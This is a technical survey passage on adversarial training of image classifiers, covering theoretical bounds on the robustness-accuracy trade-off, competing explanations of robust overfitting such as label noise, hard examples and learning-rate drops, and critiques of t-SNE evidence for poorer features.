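The class *y* is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, *p* is at least one half, and η is of the order of 1/√d. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right with probability *p*, say 95%.

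An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta\qquad\text{for an } \ell_\infty \text{ budget } \epsilon\ge 2\eta$$

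When *p* is 0.95, the factor *p*/(1−*p*) is 19, so a classifier with a clean error of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at a clean error of 4% and to 95% at 5%. The classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches this 95% limit.

The bound comes from how the classifier handles conflicts between the reliable feature and the weak features. Without an attack, the weak features match the true class, and the reliable feature contradicts them in 5% of cases. Under attack, they match the wrong class, and the reliable feature contradicts them in 95% of cases. The classifier can't tell from the input whether there was an attack, so it follows the reliable feature in the same fraction of conflicts either way. This gives the wrong answer without an attack and the right answer under one. To keep clean error at 1%, the classifier can follow the reliable feature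 in at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% of conflicts, which limits robust accuracy to 0.95 × 20% = 19%. It could gain some more robust accuracy by contradicting the features when they all agree, but it would lose much more clean accuracy for the same gain.

Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear support vector machine in this model, with η at least 4/√d and *p* at most 0.975. Natural training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training works as intended, removing all weight from the weak features, and both accuracies equal *p*. With *p* = 0.95, clean accuracy falls from above 99% to 95% because the classifier ignores evidence that an attacker can reverse.

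This explains the lost clean accuracy but neither of the other failures, because the conflict remains with infinite data, when training and test performance are the same, and does not change during training. More data can even make the drop in clean accuracy more visible. In the 2018 experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially of handwritten digits, much as data augmentation would, but reduced it when there were more. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the difference in generalisation between a robust model and a standard one.

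### Can real images allow both?

In the model with weak features, no classifier can be both robust and more than 99% accurate, because the attacker can make one class look like the other. This limit may not apply to real images. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 reply by Yang and colleagues, who found that images of different classes in real datasets tend to lie much further apart than the perturbation budget. If every image of one class is at least 2ε from every image of the other, a classifier can choose the class nearer to the input. No perturbation smaller than ε can change its answer, so it is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues concluded that existing networks have poor robustness because of the limits of training algorithms.

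Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argued that even if such a classifier exists, current networks may rely on features that an attacker can manipulate for their high accuracy. In that case, training them to be robust would still reduce their clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues raised another difficulty, that the ideal classifier may be too complicated for a network of practical size. They first showed that robustness on the training data requires relatively few parameters. For *N* training points in *d* dimensions with classes at least 2ε apart, a network with *Nd* parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify every point correctly under any perturbation smaller than ε/2.

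Robustness on new data can be vastly more expensive, even when a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly. For every dimension *d* there are two such classes, at least 2ε apart, on which the robust test error stays above a positive constant for every ReLU network (the standard kind, with piecewise linear units) with up to

$$N_d=\Omega\Big((2\epsilon)^{-\frac{d-1}{6}}\Big)$$

parameters. The bound holds for an attack budget of any fixed fraction of ε, provided that the data do not leave parts of either class too thinly covered.

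The hard examples lie on a grid. In 11 dimensions with ε = 0.05, for example, ten positions along each of the first ten axes give 10 billion grid points. Each point has an arbitrary class label, and its last coordinate is slightly above 0.5 for one class and slightly below for the other. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate has perfect clean accuracy. But a tiny perturbation can move every point's last coordinate to exactly 0.5, so a robust classifier has to recover 10 billion arbitrary labels from the other ten coordinates. The number of points that a network can label in every possible way grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network has to be exponentially large.

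This is a worst case. With ε = 0.05 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives about 10^512 parameters, ignoring constants, which is far beyond what is feasible. But real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and Li and colleagues showed that the required size then depends mainly on this smaller, intrinsic dimension *k*, though it still grows exponentially with *k*. For handwritten digits, earlier work had reduced 784 pixels to about ten dimensions. The proof also relies on nearly arbitrary labels, whereas the label of a real image follows from visible shapes.

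If images are at all like the hard cases, the result explains the robust generalisation gap, since a moderate-sized network can be robust on its training data but not on test data. It does not explain the lost clean accuracy, because the clean problem is easy. It also does not explain the late fall in robust test accuracy, because a network's size does not change during training. Wider networks did have slightly lower robust test error in the 2020 experiments.

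*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) applies similar reasoning to natural training. Minimising the ordinary training loss favours simple features because they are easier to fit than complex robust ones. If perturbations make the data harder to fit, the resulting network may have little robustness.

### The law of robustness

Another line of theory links model size to smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant *L* is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a small *L* limits how much any perturbation can change the output. Under the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved for a broad class of data distributions, a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* examples in *d* dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about *nd* parameters.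 For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 154 million, although the law omits constant factors and applies to regression rather than classification.

The law describes how smoothly a model fits its training data and does not mention robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up. They consider regression with squared error and labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² now stand for the noise in the labels, meaning the error that even a perfect predictor would make, and let *R* be the model's error on unaltered training data. The robust gap, here robust test error minus robust training error, satisfies

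$$\text{gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\epsilon\big)^2$$

A perturbation of length ε changes the model's output by at most *L*ε, so a model that fits its training labels exactly has a robust training error of at most (*L*ε)². No predictor can have a test error below σ², the variance of the label noise. For example, if σ² is 0.25 and *L*ε is 0.2, the robust training error is at most 0.04 and the robust test error is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.21.

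More and colleagues use this inequality to show that a gap implies that the set of possible robust losses is complex, and they derive a lower bound on *L* from that. For arbitrary data distributions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as in an earlier version of the law that doesn't involve robust test error. For models with small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget.

The result covers only the robust generalisation gap, and only where labels are noisy, because without label noise the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. The right-hand side also shrinks as ε grows, so the inequality cannot explain why the gap is so much larger for attacked images than for unaltered ones. The bound on *L* is also weak for images, because n^(1/d) is about 1.004 for 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates.

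### Accurate on clean data, robust only on training data

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked how adversarial training can produce networks that are accurate on unaltered test images but robust only on training images. (They use "robust overfitting" for the gap between training and test robustness, not for the late fall.)

One way to get this combination is to modify an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust, so that it returns each training image's label for every input within the perturbation budget of that image. Its predictions elsewhere stay the same. The modified classifier is perfectly robust on the training set, because every permitted perturbation of a training image still receives the correct label. On test images, it keeps the original classifier's ordinary accuracy and its vulnerability to attack.

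Li and Li proved that adding this patchwork of regions for *N* examples in *D* dimensions takes only about *ND* extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. They assume bounded inputs, classes more than two perturbation budgets apart, and an accurate but non-robust classifier of moderate size. In the worst case, a classifier that is also robust on test data needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with *D*.

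A cheap solution is not necessarily one that training would find, so they also followed adversarial training step by step on artificial data. Each input consists of patches. One patch carries the class signal and the others contain random noise. The attacker may alter only the signal patch, and the budget is large enough to cancel almost all of the signal. The network has two layers, and its training passes through three phases:

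1. Its weights align with the signal until the network can classify unaltered inputs.
2. This growth almost stops, because the attacked inputs contain too little signal to drive it further.
3. The weights align with the noise patches of individual training examples until the network can classify those examples by their noise alone.

At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. Memorising the noise that identifies a training example does not help on attacked test data, because new examples do not contain that noise. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 98.5% clean test accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy.

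Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that memorising attacked images takes extra capacity. When Li and Li made a network ten times wider, its robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% to 99.57%. The gap between training and test accuracy stayed large at first and narrowed only gradually in the larger networks.

This account explains the robust generalisation gap but not the lost clean accuracy, since clean test error in the theorem approaches zero. In the three phases, useful learning comes before memorisation, which might explain the late fall in robust test accuracy. But the theorem covers robust test error only at the end of training, so it doesn't show that the error was ever lower.

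### Exact fitting without label noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, 2021) showed that fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. Overfitting is usually associated with noise, because a model that reproduces every training label also reproduces the wrong ones.

Their simplest case is linear regression with natural training and an attack only at test time. A ridge (ℓ2) penalty of strength λ keeps the model from fitting the training data exactly. As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. The attacker may change an input only in directions that leave its true target value unchanged, so any weight the model places on those directions adds to its robust error.

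Suppose the correct output for an input is its first coordinate, and the only training example is (1, 1), with output 1. The smallest-norm exact fit has weights (0.5, 0.5), so half of its prediction for this example comes from the irrelevant second coordinate. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.5 gives weights (0.4, 0.4), which predict 0.8 for the training example. On new inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, the penalty raises the average squared error without an attack from 0.50 to 0.52, but lowers the robust error at an attack budget of 0.4 from 0.77 to 0.73.

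Donhauser and colleagues proved exact limits for these errors as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. Their calculations show that a ridge penalty of the right size improves robustness even when there are many more dimensions than examples, where it usually does little to reduce clean error.

They found the same benefit in adversarially trained linear classifiers, where the true class depended on a single coordinate. ℓ∞ perturbations can push an input across the true boundary while training keeps its old label, which in effect creates label noise. A perturbation budget of 0.1 did this to about 8% of their examples. But an exact fit still reduced robustness when they allowed only perturbations that preserved the true class. They suggest that this is because an exact fit has to give every training example a safe margin, even the most awkward ones. This spreads weight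 over many irrelevant coordinates, all of which an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit. A penalised model can instead achieve a good average margin with fewer large weights. Flipping some of the training labels even improved the unpenalised classifier, because it made an exact fit impossible, though a well-chosen penalty still did better.

This result is the most relevant to the late fall in robust accuracy. Training without a penalty moves gradually towards an exact fit, so stopping early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 dimensions, classifiers that stopped training early had lower robust test error than those that continued. This benefit has been observed but not proved for classification, and the theory covers only linear models. Early stopping also reduced clean test error in the simulations, whereas in the 2020 CIFAR-10 run clean error kept falling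 slightly while robust error rose.

### Stability and training time

Stability theory includes training time in the bound itself. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model, and a stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, analysed training that spreads the data over several communicating machines. For one machine with *N* examples, *T* updates and a constant step size μ, their bound becomes

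$$|\text{expected robust gap}|\ \le\ 2L_w\,\mu T\Big(L_{wx}\,\epsilon+\frac{L_w}{N}\Big)$$

where the gap is in the loss, $L_w$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the weights, and $L_{wx}$ measures how strongly its gradient depends on the input. This agrees with an earlier result by Xiao and colleagues for ordinary adversarial training. Each update can increase the gap. In natural training, where ε is zero, a larger dataset makes the bound as small as desired. In adversarial training the term with ε remains however many examples there are.

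Longer training also reduces the remaining optimisation error, roughly in proportion to 1/(μT). The total of the two effects first falls and then rises, as in robust overfitting. With all constants set to 1 and 50,000 examples, the total is lowest when μT is about 224 for natural training, but about 6 for adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.03. These values depend on the constants, but the calculation shows why adversarial training might need to stop much sooner.

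These are upper bounds, so the gap can grow but doesn't have to. Hosseini and colleagues did find that it grew with both the budget and the number of updates in logistic regression, but 10% of the labels in their data were wrong. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and the losses of deep networks are not convex.

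## What is the network fitting when its test robustness falls?

During robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, so the network must be learning something that helps on those images but lowers its robust accuracy on new ones. Several research groups have tried to identify what it learns by changing one part of training at a time, such as the labels, the choice of images or the learning rate. They disagree about the cause, but much of their evidence points to images that the network could not classify correctly under attack until late in training.

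### Memorising one-hot labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, by Yinpeng Dong and six colleagues, compares training on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising each image. With true labels, standard adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust training accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With random labels, TRADES again reached nearly 100%, but standard adversarial training failed to converge.

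TRADES could memorise the random labels when standard adversarial training could not because its loss includes the cross-entropy on clean images, which the network memorises first. For about 25 epochs, its clean training accuracy rose while its robust training accuracy did not. Standard adversarial training has to fit attacked images from the start, and its gradients are unstable because a small change in the weights also changes the attack. Standard adversarial training could memorise the random labels too when it began with a loss on clean images that was gradually replaced with the adversarial loss.

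Networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise attacked images one by one. The experiment does not show that they do this with true labels, or that memorisation reduces test robustness.

The team proposed that test robustness falls once the network memorises one-hot labels for images close to a class boundary. One-hot labels put all the probability on one class, but a network should not be fully confident about these images under attack. The team found no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets, where full confidence is more reasonable. They also found that the training images with the highest adversarial loss were largely the same for two networks with different random starting weights (a rank correlation of 0.85), so the difficulty seems to lie in the images. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither tests it directly.

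Their remedy comes closer to a test because it changes the training target. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each clean training image and penalises predictions on the attacked image that stray from it:

$$p_i\leftarrow\eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x_i),\qquad \text{loss}_i=\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

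Here $f_\theta$ gives class probabilities, $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, η is 0.9 and the weight *w* rises to 30 during training. Suppose the average gives the correct class a probability of 0.4, and the network's own prediction jumps to 0.9 after the learning rate drops. The average rises only to 0.45 in that epoch, so the penalty discourages sudden jumps in confidence.

The team compared this with other treatments of the labels, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

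| Training | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 84.82% |
| With label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 85.16% |
| With co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 82.22% |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 82.79% |

Temporal ensembling cut the late fall in test robustness from 5.9 points to 1.0 and raised peak robustness, but it lowered clean accuracy by two points. Label smoothing, which takes the same amount of probability from the correct class for every image, still left a fall of 4.6 points. This suggests that the harm comes from excessive confidence about particular images. Co-teaching supports the same reading, since it reduced the fall to 1.1 points by having two networks filter out suspect training examples for each other.

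### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) makes the stronger claim that adversarial training itself introduces wrong labels. An attack may change the class probabilities that a perfect classifier would give an image, but adversarial training keeps the original label. Suppose a group of attacked cat images each have a true probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for the other classes combined. If labels were drawn from those probabilities, about a tenth of the images would get a label other than "cat". Adversarial training labels them all "cat", so by the paper's definition 10% of the labels are wrong.

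The main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$, among *N* attacked images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The data quality *q* is the true probability of the assigned label, averaged over clean images. *L* bounds how quickly the class probabilities change around an image, and σ_m and σ_M are lower and upper bounds on their curvature. The last term accounts for sampling error and is only about 0.006 for 50,000 images and δ = 0.05.

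For small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the images. If every clean image clearly belonged to its class, *q* would be 1 and the bound would never be positive, so the theorem supports label noise most strongly for images that were ambiguous before the attack. The theorem assumes a single-step attack on a classifier whose predicted probabilities are the true ones, though the paper extends it to trained classifiers by adding error terms.

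The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once each, using an adversarially trained classifier, and then trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The network overfitted markedly at a perturbation budget of 16/255. It did not overfit on the unperturbed images or on images with Gaussian noise, even at a noise radius of 80/255, which the team chose to make test error comparable. The perturbation therefore has to be adversarial, but the attack does not have to adapt to the network as it trains.

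If label noise causes robust overfitting, very long runs should also show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again. In natural training, this can happen over the epochs, but usually only when many labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues trained adversarially with a fixed learning rate and saw this pattern in a fairly large network, whose robust test error began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena, but their standard runs of 200 epochs may have been too short to show the second fall.

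Ordinary wrong labels also harm robustness more than accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks fitted training sets in which some images had random labels. As the share of random labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while clean test error grew much more slowly. Early stopping reduced the harm because the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels. Label noise can therefore ruin robustness while clean accuracy still looks acceptable, much as in robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

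As a remedy, Dong and colleagues replace the copied labels with the confidence-adjusted predictions of an adversarially trained classifier. This is close to distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions.

### Removing the hard examples

If some images have labels that no longer fit once the images are attacked, training without those images should prevent overfitting. To test this, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) ranked images by learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly. The ranking was similar across architectures, training methods and random starts. Images with low stability tended to look ambiguous, but manual inspection showed that most were not simply mislabelled.

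Two later papers use similar measures. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) averages each image's adversarial loss over all epochs and ranks the images by that average. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the network misclassifies each image during training. The table shows the results at a budget of 8/255.

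| Images removed from CIFAR-10 | Robust test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The least stably learned 30% | The late fall disappears | Dong and colleagues |
| The same number at random | The late fall remains | Dong and colleagues |
| All but the easiest 10,000 | No late fall | Liu and colleagues |
| All but a random 10,000 | A late fall | Liu and colleagues |
| All but the hardest 10,000 | Close to guessing | Liu and colleagues |
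| The hardest 10,000 | Rises from 51.80% to 53.36% | Lee and colleagues |
| The easiest 10,000 | Falls from 51.80% to 49.71% | Lee and colleagues |

The random removals matter most because they hold the number of images constant, so the choice of images must have made the difference. This is evidence of cause. The result is also the reverse of ordinary overfitting, which gets worse with less data. With TRADES, the late fall in robustness disappeared only after about 50% of the images were removed.

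In the data-quality study, Dong and colleagues could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10 and 60% of CIFAR-100 in this order while losing less than one point of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. They also reported that adversarial and natural training had comparable clean accuracy when both used only high-quality images. However, natural training reached higher clean accuracy on the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 than on the high-quality half. Removing difficult images therefore narrows the difference partly by making natural training worse, so those images do not fully explain the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

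Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained networks on only the hardest 10,000 images. Natural training gave 77.60% clean accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training gave only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% from the easiest images. The hardest images are therefore useful training examples until they are adversarially perturbed.

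Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's average loss while training on the full dataset. The loss of the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the losses of harder groups fell fastest as robust test error rose. This is only a correlation, but together with the removal experiments it makes a good case that fitting the hard images causes robustness to fall.

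Lee and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly by training networks with and without the hardest 5,000 images. Robust accuracy on these images reached up to 100% when they were included and was about 0% when they were left out, although the network trained without them did well on easy images it had never seen. The gap is partly due to how the images were chosen, because the team had picked ones that networks tend to get wrong.

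Their test with wrong labels is less open to this objection. Giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest images steadily reduced robust test accuracy during training, while doing the same to the 5,000 hardest changed it little. The true labels of the hard images apparently contributed almost nothing to robustness, even though the network was fitting them. They did help with unaltered images, since clean accuracy fell in both cases.

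Liu and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that training on hard examples gives a less robust classifier. Examples come from groups with different distances between the two classes, and a group is harder when its distance $r_k$ is smaller. If a classifier trains only on group *l*, its robust error over all groups is

$$R(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

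where $p_k$ is the share of group *k*, Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*, and *g* is larger when the training group is easier. Take two equally common groups with distances 1.5 and 3, and let $g(r)=\sqrt{1-1/r^2}$, one form that the theorem allows apart from small corrections. Without an attack, training on the hard group gives an error of 7.2% and training on the easy group 4.0%. With ε = 1, the errors are 28.1% and 18.7%. An attack makes the choice of training examples matter about three times as much.

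The linear result compares finished classifiers, so it does not describe a decline over time. A second theorem, for nonlinear models, gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and this bound rises as training loss falls and the network begins to fit harder groups. In experiments at 8/255, the estimated upper bound on this constant was 39 times as high after training on the hardest 10,000 images as after training on the easiest. Neither bound measures test robustness.

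Removing hard images to reduce robust overfitting has drawbacks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, removing the hardest 10,000 images reduced clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robustness began to decline once they removed more than 20% of the images, and the best share to remove depended on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues found that hard images could still improve robustness if training stopped early.

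Lee and colleagues therefore kept all the images and softened the labels of the hard ones. In difficulty proportional label smoothing, the target probability of the correct class is 1 − (1 − λ)*s*, where *s* runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. If λ is 0.8, an image with *s* = 0.5 gets a target of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, while applying the same average smoothing equally to all images gave only 51.99%. As in the experiments with temporal ensembling, the benefit depended on which images had softer targets.

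### Small-loss examples and MLCAT

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that examples with a small loss cause robust overfitting. At small perturbation budgets, they found that the network did not overfit and most training images had a small loss. At larger budgets, the network overfitted, and the training images were a mixture of small-loss and large-loss examples. Either kind could have caused the overfitting, so the team removed each in turn at a budget of 8/255.

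Removing large-loss images starting at about epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, still left a significant late fall in test robustness. Removing small-loss images throughout training eliminated the fall. But this rule uses the current loss, so an image leaves training as soon as the network fits it well. This works like early stopping for each image separately, and would prevent close fitting whatever the images were like.

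A further experiment separated images whose loss was already small before epoch 100 from those whose loss became small later. The overfitting came mainly from the second group, many of which are probably hard images by the other papers' measures. Suppose one image has a loss of 2.5 for 100 epochs and 0.3 for the next 100, while another has a loss of 0.3 throughout. Liu and colleagues average the loss over the whole run, so the first image scores 1.4 and counts as hard. Yu and colleagues use the loss at a given epoch, so at epoch 150, after the network has fitted the first image, both count as small-loss images.

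The term "small loss" also covers fairly high losses. In their later experiments on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues counted any loss below 1.5 as small, and a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class. For CIFAR-100 they set the threshold at 4.0, or 1.8%. The network still misclassifies some images whose loss is below these thresholds.

The different measures do not fully explain the disagreement. If fitting the hardest images causes the fall, removing large-loss images at epoch 100 should have prevented it. Perhaps the network went on to overfit images of moderate difficulty, which would be consistent with the data-quality study, where the fall disappeared only after about 30% of the images had been removed. Lee and colleagues also removed the hardest 10% from epoch 90 onward, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 51.80% to 52.56%. A fairer comparison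 would remove equal numbers of images by current loss and by average loss, in the same network and at the same epoch.

Yu and colleagues used their finding to design minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps small-loss images in training but raises their loss. One version scales each such image's loss up to the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.5 has its loss and gradient tripled, which acts like a larger learning rate and prevents the network from converging to a close fit. The other version shifts the network's weights in the direction that increases the loss on small-loss images, then computes the training update at the shifted weights.

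| Method (PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | PGD accuracy, best to last | AutoAttack accuracy, best to last |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29% to 44.43% | 47.99% to 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% to 56.87% | 28.12% to 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% to 57.65% | 50.70% to 50.32% |

Loss scaling appears to prevent overfitting when robustness is measured with PGD, but under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than an ordinary one at any stage of training. Yu and colleagues included this version only to test their explanation, and it is a weak test because a network that never becomes very robust has less robustness to lose. Weight perturbation still improves robustness under AutoAttack, but it also does so when applied to all images, so the improvement is not specific evidence that small-loss images cause the overfitting.

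### A trainer that outpaces the attacker

None of this explains why the network starts to fit the harmful images when it does. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a game between a trainer that updates the weights and an attacker that updates the images. At a high learning rate the two are in balance, and robust training accuracy levels off because the trainer cannot fit all of the attacker's changes. A lower learning rate gives the trainer an advantage by letting the network draw finer boundaries around individual images.

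When the team moved the learning rate drop to different points in training, robust overfitting began whenever the drop occurred. It did not appear by the end of training if the rate stayed constant. Dividing the rate by a larger number, up to 20, made the overfitting steadily worse. The drop therefore triggers overfitting in their setting, but these experiments don't establish what the network learns afterwards.

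One experiment tested later checkpoints on attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. With a constant learning rate, the network never classified more than 25% of them correctly. After the learning rate dropped, it classified most of them correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to test images. In the experiments on hard images and on small-loss images, the damage to test robustness was also associated with images that the network had only just managed to fit.

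Wang and colleagues explain the fall in test robustness using non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns to a training image of a cat. Before the learning rate drops, the network classifies the altered image as a dog. Afterwards it memorises the image as a cat, and so learns to treat the dog-like patterns as evidence for "cat". An attacker can then make the network classify a test image of a dog as a cat by adding more dog-like patterns, which are easy to find when starting from a picture of a dog.

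This explanation predicts that if the network often mistook training cats for dogs before the learning rate drop, it will more often mistake test dogs for cats after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew after the drop but stayed close to zero when the learning rate was constant. Attacked test images also contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the network mistook them for. Other explanations of robust overfitting do not obviously predict either result.

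They also added non-robust patterns of different strengths to the clean data before adversarial training. Stronger patterns led to a larger loss of test robustness after the learning-rate drop. Without the drop, the loss was much smaller. This is causal evidence that such patterns can reduce test robustness, although the added patterns were stronger than those in the original data.

After the learning rate drops, the proposed remedies either weaken the trainer or use a stronger attack. To weaken the trainer, they make the drop smaller or add a loss term that restrains close fitting. ReBAT, a method built from these ideas, showed little or no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs.

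### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The label-noise and game accounts describe much the same event. In the cat example, the label-noise account is that "cat" is a partly wrong label for the attacked image, and the game account describes what the network learns from fitting that label. The accounts differ on whether overfitting requires a contest between trainer and attacker. The fixed set of perturbed images caused overfitting without one, which suggests that the contest is unnecessary. But those images still contained patterns from other classes, so the network could have learned the same false associations from them.

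The accounts disagree on whether robust overfitting requires a drop in the learning rate. Dong and colleagues observed it without one, in long runs at a fixed rate, and Rice and colleagues saw it before any drop on SVHN, where they started from a low rate. A drop is better understood as one way of enabling the network to fit individual images closely. A low starting rate or a very long run can do the same.

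Under the label-noise account, overfitting should keep getting worse as the perturbation budget grows, if larger budgets make labels noisier. Wang and colleagues instead found that it was worst at about 10/255 and milder at larger budgets. Wei and colleagues also measured a smaller fall in robustness at 16/255 than at 8/255. These results are consistent with the label-noise account if the network cannot fit its noisy labels under a very strong attack, since noisy labels do harm only when the network fits them. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear models applies only when training loss is low.

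Lin's 2025 thesis, based partly on work published in 2024, proposes more broadly that in natural, robust and catastrophic overfitting alike, networks "over-memorise" particular training patterns and generalise worse as a result. Wang and colleagues assume the opposite, that robust overfitting must be caused by something that distinguishes adversarial training from natural training. Memorisation could be common to both, but it would not explain why natural training on the hardest 10,000 images gives 77.60% clean accuracy while adversarial training on them gives almost no robustness. That difference must come from what the attack does to those images.

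## Are the features of adversarially trained networks poorer?

Explanations based on memorisation concern how a network treats particular training images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general explanation: adversarial training produces features that separate the classes badly. They argued that features within a class are too dissimilar for the network to find a clear pattern, and that features of different classes are too similar. They suggested this may cause low clean accuracy, limited robustness and large generalisation gaps, and designed a training method, ATFS, to correct it.

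Features can be "poorer" in at least three senses. They may separate the network's own classes badly, be of little use for other tasks, or change too much when an attacker alters the image. Researchers have measured all three, and the results differ.

### The evidence from t-SNE plots

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with natural training, standard adversarial training, TRADES and a fourth method, which they call AWP in one place and MART in another. They used t-SNE to plot features from the second-to-last layer in two dimensions, for both clean test images and test images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

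After natural training, the clean images formed tight groups by class, and the attacked images lay far from the clean ones. After adversarial training of any kind, both clean and attacked images of each class were spread out and overlapped with those of other classes.

What such a plot can show depends on how t-SNE works. It tries to place points on the page so that neighbours among the original features are also neighbours on the page. For each point *i*, it turns the distances to all the other points into probabilities:

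$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

The $x$'s are feature vectors. The algorithm chooses a separate width σ_i for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the page until their neighbour probabilities match those of the feature vectors as closely as possible.

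t-SNE adjusts the width for each feature vector, which hides differences in scatter. Suppose one feature vector has two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and another has two at distances 10 and 20. With widths of 1 and 10 respectively, the neighbours' probabilities are 82% and 18% in both cases. t-SNE therefore tends to draw the two neighbourhoods at a similar size, although one is ten times more spread out. This makes a t-SNE plot a poor guide to how similar the features within a class are.

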